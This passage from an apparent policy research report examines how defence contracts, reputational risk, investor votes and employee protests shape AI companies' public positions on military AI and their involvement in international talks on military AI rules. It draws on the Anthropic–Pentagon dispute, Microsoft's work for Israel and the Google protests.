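Defence contracts do not always stop a company from contradicting its customer in public. Anthropic had an agreement worth up to $200 million and a Top Secret clearance, and it hoped to win much more public-sector work. Its chief executive still published his objections to autonomous weapons, and he repeated them after the defence secretary had threatened the company.

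The contract gave Anthropic an occasion to speak. Without it, Amodei would have had no clause to refuse, and his views on weapons would have remained in an essay. In the negotiation, he had to state exactly which uses the company would not support and why. The lawsuits then made details about testing and control public, so diplomats could read them without a security clearance.

A weaker claim, that contracts make public criticism less likely, is more plausible. Hegseth said that the other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. They may have disagreed with Anthropic, thought the law was enough or preferred to argue in private, but they may also have kept quiet to protect their business. The designation has since made speaking out riskier for everyone, whatever the courts decide. Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands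 "or risk being designated a national security threat". In court filings, trade associations and employees of other AI companies described similar fears. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic makes the same point in its request for a rehearing.

The appeals court agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, and upheld the exclusion only because the company had refused a contract term. On that reasoning, a supplier that accepted the Pentagon's terms and then called for a treaty in Geneva should be safe from designation. But in his memorandum, Michael, a senior official, listed hostile remarks in the press among the reasons for treating a company as a security risk. A firm that earns most of its income from the Pentagon might therefore stay silent because it can't be sure the court's reasoning would protect it.

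Anthropic made its case to the Pentagon, the American public and the courts, but not to the GGE, where it has no named role. Its claim that frontier models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons is directly relevant to what the GGE has to decide, and it could have put the claim in a paper or asked a friendly delegation to present it. The contract does not explain why it did neither, because Anthropic was already risking far more by defying Hegseth than it would have by sending a technical paper to Geneva. More likely, it did neither because the Pentagon was about to decide how it could use Claude, while the GGE was still arguing over a draft that might never bind the United States.

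One case is not enough to show how contracts affect other firms, and Anthropic is an unusual one. It sells mainly to private customers, its founders set it up to work on AI safety, and the government wanted its models even while punishing it. A better test would be to follow several companies from before their first defence contract to some years after it, and compare what they said about military AI in public, to their own governments and at international meetings. Private advice would be harder to collect than public statements, but contractors would have most reason to voice criticism in private.

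## Reputational risk and the audiences that impose it

Reputational risk is the loss a firm can expect from what a particular audience comes to believe about it. It equals the probability that the audience forms the belief, multiplied by what the firm would then lose. Suppose a software company estimates a one in ten chance that a story about its work on drones will lose it $50 million in subscriptions. Its expected loss among consumers is $5 million. If the same story has a one in five chance of winning it a $40 million contract with a defence ministry, the expected gain is $8 million, which more than offsets the loss.

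A story about a firm's military work can damage its reputation even if the story is false, but only among people who hear it. A small contract that makes headlines can therefore hurt a firm more than a large one that nobody notices.

### Consumers

The best test of consumer opinion came on the weekend of 28 February 2026, just after the Pentagon had cut off Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to supply its classified networks. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports estimates from the app-data company Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday to Saturday (nearly fourfold). Over the four days to 3 March, they averaged three times the daily rate of the previous 30 days.

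| Change from the day before, United States | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, 1 March | −5% | +8% |

Claude's downloads doubled in two days, and its in-app subscription revenue rose 28% on the Friday and 25% on the Saturday. On 2 March, Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time.

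These percentages make the change in the market look larger than it was. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's, and its US daily users were only 2% below the previous week's level. Lee does not give the number of uninstalls or explain how Sensor Tower estimates them, and someone who deletes an app may keep paying for the account. Claude had already climbed about 100 places in Apple's US rankings between 28 January and 22 February, before Hegseth's ultimatum, so the dispute explains the last jump better than the whole rise. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear, and the figures here end on 3 March, too early to show it.

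The users were also reacting to a simplified story. Lee writes of Claude's "refusal to partner with the Department of War", but Anthropic was already a supplier and wanted to remain one, subject to two limits. Downloads of Google's Gemini rose by 9% a day over the same two days, although Google had its own Pentagon agreement, so some people who left ChatGPT in protest may have moved to another military supplier.

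### Business customers and Microsoft's work for Israel

A company that builds products on an AI model has more practical worries than someone choosing an app. It needs to know that the service will keep running and that the supplier will leave its data alone. Many of the business customers who contacted Anthropic after the designation may have had no view on autonomous weapons.

The second worry, about data, explains much of what happened to Microsoft. *The Role of Private Actors in Military AI Governance* (Ganeeva, 2026) cites press reports that the Israeli military signed a three-year, $133 million contract with the company in 2021. In May 2025, after reports about the use of its technology in Gaza, the company said two reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

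On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) said it had hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. It also said that its standard terms of service prohibited this kind of use, which made it hard for the company to do nothing if the report was right.

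On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" some cloud and AI services to a unit in the ministry. Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators worked from Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages, and never looked at the ministry's files. They found evidence that supported parts of The Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources knew things that Microsoft could not find out without breaking its promises of privacy.

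A cloud company's business customers want it not to read their data, while campaigners and some investors want it to notice when a customer breaks the rules. Microsoft can check its own invoices and staff e-mails without upsetting business customers, but if it relies on those records, it may learn of an abuse only through press reports.

The decision had little effect on Israel. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that it did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the armed forces. Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the unit's work from moving to the military's other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final account of the affair, mentions reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor. Microsoft still sells the ministry software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation.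 It also promised stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts, partly to provide "predictability for our customers".

During the same period, Microsoft was paying for UN discussions of military AI. It gave UNIDIR $250,000 in 2025 and another $30,000 in the first three months of 2026, according to the *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026). The 2025 donation was about 2% of the institute's voluntary contributions that year, more than France or the United States gave. Microsoft was the only company listed as a donor. The accounts do not show how much went to work on AI. The Israeli contract had averaged about $44 million a year, nearly 180 times the 2025 donation.

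On 4 June 2026, UNIDIR (2026) announced that Microsoft was co-sponsoring its conference on AI, security and ethics later that month. Microsoft published the outcome of the Israeli inquiry the same day (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*). The timing was probably a coincidence, but it shows how closely the company's two roles overlap.

### Investors

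Investors can question a company's management, vote against it or sell their shares. At Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2025, some investors asked for a report on how well the company prevents customers from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights or IHL. The proposal received 26.34% of votes, a large minority for a new proposal. The vote came more than two months after Microsoft had cut off the Israeli unit, so that decision had not satisfied these shareholders.

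Investors disagreed about what the vote meant. GeekWire reported that Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large funds on how to vote, supported the proposal, while its competitor Glass Lewis opposed it. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, saw the proposal as part of a campaign to boycott Israel, and ADL (2025) welcomed its defeat. Conceding more to one group of shareholders would have led Microsoft to anger another.

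Shareholders vote on a similar proposal on 8 December 2026. Its 56 sponsors hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, compared with $80 million the year before, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). That is still a tiny fraction of Microsoft's shares. The sponsors complain that the second review began only after the press had found the misuse, and that the final summary falls short of the company's promise to share the findings.

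At Palantir a similar proposal received 13% of the votes in June 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026), which supported it, calculated that 56% of votes from outside the company were in favour, after removing the shares of founders and other insiders and assuming that they had all voted against. If so, insiders cast about three-quarters of the votes, and outside investors could not have won. The vote was only partly about military AI, because the sponsors were at least as concerned about immigration enforcement and policing. Palantir opposed the assessment they wanted, arguing that it would produce nothing "materially useful" and that confidentiality agreements were an obstacle to it.

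Some investors have sold their shares in Palantir. The Norwegian asset manager Storebrand excluded the company because Palantir's work for Israel might expose Storebrand to the risk of breaching international humanitarian law, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Thiel’s Palantir Dumped by Norwegian Investor over Work for Israel*. The stake was worth $24 million, and Palantir's share price rose by nearly 3% that Friday, according to Globes' *Norwegian firm disinvests from Palantir over Israel ties*. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, has also sold its shares. When one fund sells, another investor buys, so a few exclusions have little effect on a company whose revenue is growing. Palantir's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 85% higher than a year earlier, according to Quartr's *Palantir Technologies (PLTR) AGM 2026 summary* (2026).

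Norway has meanwhile weakened one of the best-known systems for excluding companies on ethical grounds. Under interim rules described in the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*, the council no longer recommends which companies the government pension fund should exclude. It only passes information to Norges Bank, which manages the fund. Norges Bank did vote for the Palantir proposal.

### Campaigners and governments

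Campaigners buy little from technology firms, so they put pressure on them by changing what other audiences believe. Privacy International and PAX want companies to stop supplying AI for the use of force until there are international rules and effective safeguards. They also ask investors to demand guarantees from the companies they finance. Anthropic's two limits fell far short of this standard, and the campaigners point out that US forces reportedly used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran even with those limits in place. A firm that refuses part of a military contract may not win approval from the people who most oppose the work.

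Governments can reward or punish a firm more than any other audience because they can be both its customer and its regulator. Anthropic's refusal made Claude the most popular app in the United States on the same weekend that the president called the company a "Radical Left AI company". Opinion did not divide simply along party lines. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was "applaudable" for a company to stand by its ethics and business choices against the government. But her approval and a week of extra downloads could not replace the revenue Anthropic thought it might lose if defence contractors left.

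### Firms that are proud of defence work

Palantir and Anduril have largely avoided this conflict by choosing their audience. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argued in *The Technological Republic* (2025), written with Nicholas Zamiska, that software engineers have a duty to help defend their country. Anduril builds uncrewed combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle an area before they strike. People who object to weapons are not its customers, so a story about Anduril arming a drone is more likely to help the company than embarrass it. Both firms risk more by looking hesitant to a defence ministry than by offending those people.

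Palantir is more exposed than Anduril because it also sells to hospitals and businesses. It has a human rights policy too, which the nuns who sponsored the shareholder proposal used to argue that the company was failing its own commitments. A company that is proud of its defence work avoids the charge of hypocrisy for working with armies, but it can still face complaints about what those armies do.

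### Is it safer to stay away?

The case for staying away from talks on military AI is that few people notice who is missing. A firm that sends a speaker puts its name beside the subject of weapons in a public programme. Journalists and campaigners can then ask about its contracts, which it may have promised to keep secret, and later compare its conduct with the speaker's recommendations. An absent firm avoids all this without giving anything up, and it can still benefit from any sensible rules that others agree.

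The programme of UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026), held in June, lists speakers from Palantir, the German defence-technology firm Helsing and the Norwegian arms manufacturer Kongsberg, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or Anduril. This partly fits the argument about reputational risk, since Palantir and Kongsberg are already widely associated with defence and a panel in Geneva would hardly strengthen that association. But by June the Pentagon's dealings with the frontier labs had been in the news for months, so customers would have learned little from seeing the labs attend. Fear of being linked with weapons is therefore a weak explanation for the labs' absence, and it cannot explain Anduril's.

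Firms that attended the UN conference did have to share a programme with their critics. A panel on investors included Samuel Jones of the Heartland Initiative. According to the Business and Human Rights Centre, the Initiative had helped write a report naming Palantir among the companies that need closer scrutiny. Representatives of Microsoft, Helsing and Kongsberg spoke on the next panel. But the difficult questions about Microsoft's work for Israel came from reporters, employees and shareholders, who could ask them outside the conference.

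The point about statements has the most support. Once Microsoft had written that its terms prohibited mass surveillance, it could not easily keep serving the unit, and shareholders are still holding it to its promise to share findings. But the company made these commitments to customers and the public, and would have made them without any involvement with UNIDIR. The argument is strongest for a firm whose military contracts are little known and whose customers would object to them. For other firms, attending probably adds little to the risk they already face.

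### Ethics washing

Critics of corporate participation often argue the opposite, that attending is a cheap way to look responsible. They call this "ethics washing", a show of ethical concern that wins trust without changing what the firm does. The price can be low. In its appeal for donations to the 2026 conference, UNIDIR (2026) set no minimum and offered to put donors' logos on the event's web page. UN officials also want companies there. In UN News' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2025), Gosia Loy, UNIDIR's co-deputy head, called their involvement "absolutely indispensable".

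Microsoft makes some use of this credibility. In its summary of the Israeli inquiry, it lists "multistakeholder forums" among the ways it consults outsiders on human rights, though it does not name UNIDIR's. Ganeeva, who worked for Microsoft until 2021, found that the company promotes flexible principles over treaties and has little control over how a powerful military customer uses its products. That account ends in May 2025, before the September cut-off showed that Microsoft could enforce its terms, at least after a newspaper had investigated.

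If credibility were both cheap and valuable, however, more firms would buy it. Google, Amazon and OpenAI could each easily afford to give $250,000, but none of them is a UNIDIR donor. They either think the credibility is worth very little or see a risk in being visible. Contributors who chose not to be named are even harder to accuse of ethics washing, because a firm can't win admiration for work it keeps secret. The two claims may also hold for different audiences, since a diplomat may be impressed by a logo that ChatGPT users never see.

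Researchers could test whether visibility harms firms by comparing pairs with similar military contracts, where one firm attends talks on military AI rules and the other does not. They could count how often journalists and shareholders cite attendance in their complaints. If visibility is harmful, the firm that attends should face more complaints, and firms should become quieter after a scandal. After the Israeli affair, however, Microsoft gave UNIDIR more money and sponsored the conference, which suggests that it did not consider being seen there very harmful.

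That would be true both of a company buying respectability and of one that sincerely wants rules. Telling them apart would require knowing which clauses a firm proposed, whether any of them would cost it sales, and whether it put them into its own contracts before anyone required it to. For Microsoft, the evidence could include whether its new reviews lead it to turn down work and what it tells UNIDIR's drafters about the Israeli case. Microsoft knows first-hand how a supplier can miss serious misuse of its own service, and that knowledge would be far more useful to the drafters than a donation.

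## Employee protest and its effects

Employees can put pressure on a firm in a way that customers and shareholders can't, because the firm needs them to do the work. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways a dissatisfied member of an organisation can respond, by objecting ("voice") or by leaving ("exit"). Managers take an objection more seriously if they think the employee might resign over it, but they no longer have to listen once the employee has left.

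Employees use "voice" when they object to a firm's decisions through petitions, union drives or sit-ins. They use "exit" when they resign, though those who publish their reasons also use voice. A firm that dismisses protesters forces them to exit and warns the remaining employees against protesting.

Most protests over military AI have been against a contract, which the employer can drop on its own. Protesters who call for international rules are addressing governments, and ask their employer only for support. A firm can therefore satisfy most of its protesters by dropping a contract, without helping to set international rules.

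### Project Maven, 2018

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find vehicles and other objects in drone footage with machine learning, and Google supplied software and engineers. Many employees learned of Google's involvement from the press in March 2018. About 3,000 of them then signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai, which Global News printed in full in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". They warned that the work would damage the company's "ability to compete for talent". They did not mention a treaty or the UN.

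Managers defended the contract at first. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. A spokesman said most people had signed before the company could explain itself, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. The company also described the contract as a test, "for non-offensive uses only" (Fortune, 2018). More than 4,000 people signed, and about a dozen employees resigned.

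In June Google said it would not renew its Maven contract, and days later it published its AI principles. In October it declined to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said the work might conflict with those principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. Maven continued with other suppliers.

The demand for a treaty came from outside Google. *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, a letter published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and signed by 1,179 academics and researchers, urged Google's executives to join the call for a ban on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had asked for the same thing in March. Google replied with a statement defending Maven but took no position on a treaty, according to the campaign's *Google, other companies must endorse ban*. DeepMind had told a British parliamentary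 committee in 2016, two years before the protest and without any pressure from a petition, that it supported "a ban by international treaty".

Some tech workers took their concerns to Geneva. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Rise of the tech workers* records that Amr Gaber, a Google software engineer, spoke in a personal capacity at a campaign briefing during the August 2018 CCW meeting, and that a tech worker from Dublin addressed delegates that November. Google employees also sent the new principles to the campaign's coordinator and thanked her for her input. But these contacts did not lead Google to join the talks.

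### Microsoft and Amazon, 2018–19

Microsoft's managers responded differently to a similar protest. In October 2018, anonymous employees published a letter urging the company not to bid for the cloud contract that Google had just decided not to pursue. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied in a blog post that the company would keep selling to the US military, take part in public debate about the rules for military AI, and help employees who objected to a project move to another one.

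In February 2019 more than 200 Microsoft employees signed a letter against a $479 million contract to adapt the company's HoloLens headsets for soldiers. They wanted Microsoft to cancel the contract and stop developing weapons technology altogether. Chief executive Satya Nadella refused, saying the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. The army later expanded the programme, and Anduril took it over in 2025 after years of technical trouble.

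The Amazon protest was mostly about policing. In 2018 about 450 employees asked Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, to stop selling facial recognition to police and to stop hosting Palantir, which worked for the US immigration authorities. Bezos also defended working with the Pentagon. Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to police in 2020, only after George Floyd's murder set off protests across the United States.

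### Project Nimbus and the DeepMind letter

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract, announced in 2021, under which Google and Amazon provide cloud and AI services to the Israeli government. That October about 400 employees of Google and Amazon signed a letter calling on the companies to withdraw. Employees opposed to the contract organised under the name No Tech for Apartheid, and on 16 April 2024 some of them held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and, by the group's count, about 50 in all.

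Google said that Nimbus was not meant for highly sensitive or classified work, or for military work related to weapons or intelligence. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) describes Nimbus as supplying Israel's armed forces and leading arms manufacturers with AI tools. The Nimbus contract is still in force.

A quieter protest followed within DeepMind in 2024, when nearly 200 employees signed a letter asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations, according to TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop AI Military Contracts* (2024). They had a particular reason to feel misled, because the 2014 agreement to sell the lab to Google ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology, according to an account by Demis Hassabis quoted in Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then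 I quit*. Google kept the contracts, and in early 2025 it removed the weapons clause from its principles.

### Microsoft's work for Israel, 2024–25

Microsoft also dismissed people who protested against its work for the Israeli military. Hossam Nasr, who worked on the Azure cloud service, helped start an internal group called No Azure for Apartheid. In October 2024 he organised a vigil on the company's campus for people killed in Gaza, and the company dismissed him by telephone the next day, according to In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. In April 2025 it dismissed an employee who interrupted a speech by Mustafa Suleyman, by then head of its AI business, at its 50th anniversary celebration. It dismissed four more in August after protesters camped on the campus and seven people, two of them current employees, occupied Smith's office.

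A month later Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit. The timing suggests that the sit-in was not the cause, because Microsoft had announced its investigation in response to The Guardian's report before the camp and the occupation. Earlier protests may still have mattered, since in May the company had named employees' concerns as one reason for its first review. Microsoft did not end all its work for the Israeli military, as the protesters had wanted.

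### The letters of early 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic led to the first large protest organised jointly by employees of rival AI companies. In a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", staff at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders not to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that another would give in. HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* quotes them as saying that this tactic "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

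The open letter from Google and OpenAI employees gained signatures quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the total at nearly a thousand.

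No Tech for Apartheid, the Alphabet Workers Union and other groups published a separate statement to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They also asked for US legislation to restrict the use of AI in violence and mass surveillance, which went further towards public rules than the Maven letter had. But they too left out the UN talks.

On 9 March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit. They signed in a personal capacity, and the most senior was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's Pentagon agreement. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had "deserved more deliberation than they got".

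OpenAI kept the agreement but added wording on domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Employee protest was only part of the reason, since customers were also deleting ChatGPT that week.

### Google's classified contract and the resignations

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) gives the most detailed inside account of a campaign against a military contract. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, reasoned that Google could ignore the departure of a hundred engineers but not of a few people it could hardly replace. He therefore focused on Jeff Dean, who helped lead the work on Google's Gemini models and had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose any deal without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

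Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for Google's defence contracts. It would prohibit untargeted profiling and autonomous targeting without human control, but allow uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud business, would advise on each contract and could delay it by up to ten days. If Pichai overruled the body, all the company's AI employees would be informed in a yearly report. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April, and Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment.

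When news of a likely agreement leaked later that month, about 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes". According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, the directors and vice-presidents among them signed openly. Google made the agreement anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that the letter eventually drew about a thousand signatures (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

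On 5 May DeepMind employees in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They wanted Google to stop Israel and the US military from using its AI, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Beatrice Nolan notes in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) that theirs would be the first union at any frontier AI lab.

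Other employees left. Turner's last day was 9 June. René Mayrhofer, who had been responsible for Android platform security, announced his resignation the same month and wrote that "none of this is being debated or communicated within the company". eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has 'Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026) reports that he immediately stopped doing AI work the Pentagon might use and served out his notice until the end of August. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had stopped working in April by combining sick leave with holiday. Biddle reported that she resigned in October over the company's US and Israeli military contracts and urged her colleagues to "stay human".

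Dean also left, in August. Fortune (2026) reported his departure and those of several other prominent researchers, on the day Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman. Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had honoured his pledge by leaving, but conceded that no public information connects the departure with the Pentagon.

### Why some protests changed conduct

| Protest | Demand | People involved | Management's response | Lasting result |
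|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract; never build warfare technology | More than 4,000 signatories; about a dozen resignations | Defended the contract, then let it expire | AI principles, with a weapons clause until 2025 |
| Amazon, 2018 | Stop selling facial recognition to police; stop hosting Palantir | About 450 signatories | Refused | Halt to police sales from 2020, after wider protests |
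| Microsoft, army headsets, 2019 | Cancel the contract; stop developing weapons technology | More than 200 signatories | Refused | Contract continued |
| Google and Amazon, Project Nimbus, 2021–24 | Withdraw from the contract | About 400 signatories in 2021; about 50 dismissed by Google in 2024 | Kept the contract | Contract continues |
| DeepMind letter, 2024 | Drop military contracts | Nearly 200 signatories | Kept the contracts | Union request in 2026 |
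| Microsoft, work for Israel, 2024–25 | End work for the Israeli military | A small group; at least six dismissed | Dismissals, two inquiries | Some services to one unit cut off |
| Google and OpenAI, joint letter, 2026 | Refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Nearly 1,000 signatories | Both accepted "all lawful purposes" | Wording on surveillance in OpenAI's contract |
| Google, classified work, 2026 | Refuse all classified contracts | About 600 signatories, later about 1,000 | Signed the contract | At least three resignations; union request |

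Protesters have had the most success against contracts that were small or that the firm had not yet won. Greene told staff that Maven was worth only $9 million, although leaked e-mails showed that Google's sales staff hoped for far more later. The $10 billion cloud contract was much larger, but Google gave up only the chance to bid for it. Turner says Google also withdrew a bid for a drone contract in 2026, which suggests its internal reviews can still stop some work before it starts. Similarly, Boston Dynamics dropped a single sale of robots to a police supplier after employees objected.

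Public attention helped when it came with evidence of a particular use, as in The Guardian's report on Microsoft. Employees who oppose a classified contract for "all lawful purposes" have no such evidence, because neither they nor their employer can see what the military does with the model. The researcher told Beatrice Nolan that many of Google's staff didn't know about the agreement. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told the same reporter that the company had since closed its internal social network and many mailing lists, which made it harder to organise.

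Protests have also become smaller. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, so the 4,000 who signed the Maven letter were nearly 5% of them. It now has roughly 190,000, so a thousand signatures amount to about 0.5%. Laura Nolan attributes the employees' weaker position partly to layoffs and to managers' hope that AI will replace engineers.

But giving in to employees has also become riskier. When Google left Maven, it lost a small contract and some goodwill at the Pentagon. By April 2026, it had seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from much of its business for refusing similar terms. Pichai would therefore have had stronger reasons to refuse employees' demands than in 2018, even if they had been as powerful as they were then.

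The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that Dean's signature on the brief added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about Google, which dated from the company's withdrawal from Maven. But nobody is known to have told Pichai that they would leave if he signed the contract, so Turner's theory about scarce staff remains largely untested. Turner infers that Dean made no such threat, because the contract contains no binding limits. Dean may instead have threatened to leave and failed to change Pichai's mind. He left in August, after Google had signed.

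US labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but it is unclear how far that covers objections to a customer. Some of the employees dismissed over Nimbus took their case to the National Labor Relations Board. The dismissals at Google and Microsoft mostly followed sit-ins, disruptions or gatherings on company property. Signing a letter has been fairly safe, but managers also find letters easiest to ignore.

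A recognised union would give DeepMind's British staff a permanent organisation and some protection for its representatives, but not a say in who the company's customers are. If Google refuses to recognise the unions voluntarily, a public body can order it to, but the company would then have to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. A union could still raise the subject of military work, and it might survive its leaders' resignations more easily than an informal group would.

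### Does protest lead firms towards international rules?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed Google's withdrawal from Maven and urged other companies to do the same and to support a treaty. This suggests an argument that protest can lead to international rules. Protest can do a firm enough harm that it gives up some military work. The firm won't want its competitors to profit from that work, so it has a reason to favour rules that bind everyone. It will then take its knowledge to the forums where states write those rules.

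Google's decision in 2018 not to renew its Project Maven contract supports the premise that employee protest can make military work no longer worthwhile for a firm, but most later cases do not. Google's managers may also have expected little from the contract and had little to lose by dropping it. The premise holds best for a firm that sells mainly to civilians and earns little from defence, a description that fit Google much better in 2018 than it does now.

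A firm that has limited itself has reason to want the same limits for its rivals. Google had lost business to competitors that took over work on Maven, and a treaty or a US law could have removed their advantage. But a firm can catch up by dropping its own limit, as Google did in 2025, and this is quicker than persuading 128 states to agree. For a self-imposed limit to lead a firm to support shared rules, employees would have to keep up the pressure for as long as the negotiations last.

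There is least evidence that protest moves a firm from favouring rules to helping write them. Google gave its protesters much of what they wanted in 2018 but has no named role in the GGE or in UNIDIR's projects. Microsoft refused to drop its military contracts, said it would join the public debate instead, and later helped found the UN roundtable on military AI. This comparison weighs against the idea that successful protest leads a firm to help write rules. But two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Microsoft's large international affairs staff may explain its involvement better than its response to employees does.

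Employees might instead bypass the firm and advise negotiators themselves, as Gaber did. Diplomats then hear from someone who has worked on the technology but probably cannot describe confidential tests or commit the company to anything. Turner has published a version of his proposal that any supplier of cloud and AI services could use. This version is closer to norm-setting than a petition is, because a ministry or drafting group could adopt its clauses.

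Turner had less success when he tried to involve researchers outside the company. At a conference in Paris in February 2026, he asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, to support Anthropic publicly. Russell said from the stage that the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI would probably poll its members on a statement. Turner says that neither the poll nor the statement followed, and that the association's interim director told him it could not act before the Pentagon's deadline. Turner thinks fear of the Trump administration partly explains why prominent researchers stayed silent, though he has no direct evidence of their reasons.

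AI employees are not generally reluctant to address governments. In July 2026 more than 1,290 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help develop a verifiable way to slow AI development, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, so employees took little risk in doing so. By contrast, a call for a treaty on autonomous weapons would have opposed the declared policy of the US government, an important customer. It also would not have helped employees stop a contract within the next few weeks.

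### Those who leave and those who approve

One objection to protest is that it removes the people who care most about the problem from the firm. Hirschman worried about this in general, because the members who first notice a decline are often the first to leave, and they would also have been the best at resisting it. Even a few resignations among a thousand signatories can matter if those who leave are organisers, who are harder to replace. Turner, who has since left DeepMind, says he recruited 8 of the 18 people from the lab who signed the brief supporting Anthropic, which was the most visible act of dissent at DeepMind.

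Staying has a drawback too, because insiders who object may have little influence. Hirschman described how officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War kept their posts as licensed dissenters. Their colleagues knew in advance what they would say and could discount it. Turner makes a similar criticism of Hassabis, who told his biographer that he wanted a seat "at the table" when safety questions arose. Turner asks when that seat would ever produce a binding limit if it could not produce even one in Google's contract. Hassabis may have prevented something worse in private, but employees could not see it, so they had little reason to trust that staying would work for them either.

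Former employees can also speak more freely, within the limits of their confidentiality agreements. Laura Nolan has spoken publicly about military AI for years since she left. Former employees' knowledge helps negotiators while it is fresh, but someone who resigned in 2018 has no inside knowledge of the models that armed forces use in 2026. Resignations can therefore bring experts into the public debate but also leave the firm with fewer people who would press it to share what it learns later.

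Employees who support defence work have left much less of a record, because they don't need to petition a company to do what it already does. They argue that soldiers of a democracy deserve good tools, that elected governments should decide how to use them, and that a small minority of employees should not choose a company's customers for everyone else. The last point has some force, since even In These Times, which sympathises with the protesters, calls them a small fraction of the workforce. But people who don't sign a protest letter may be indifferent, afraid or unaware of it, so their silence can't be counted as approval of defence work.

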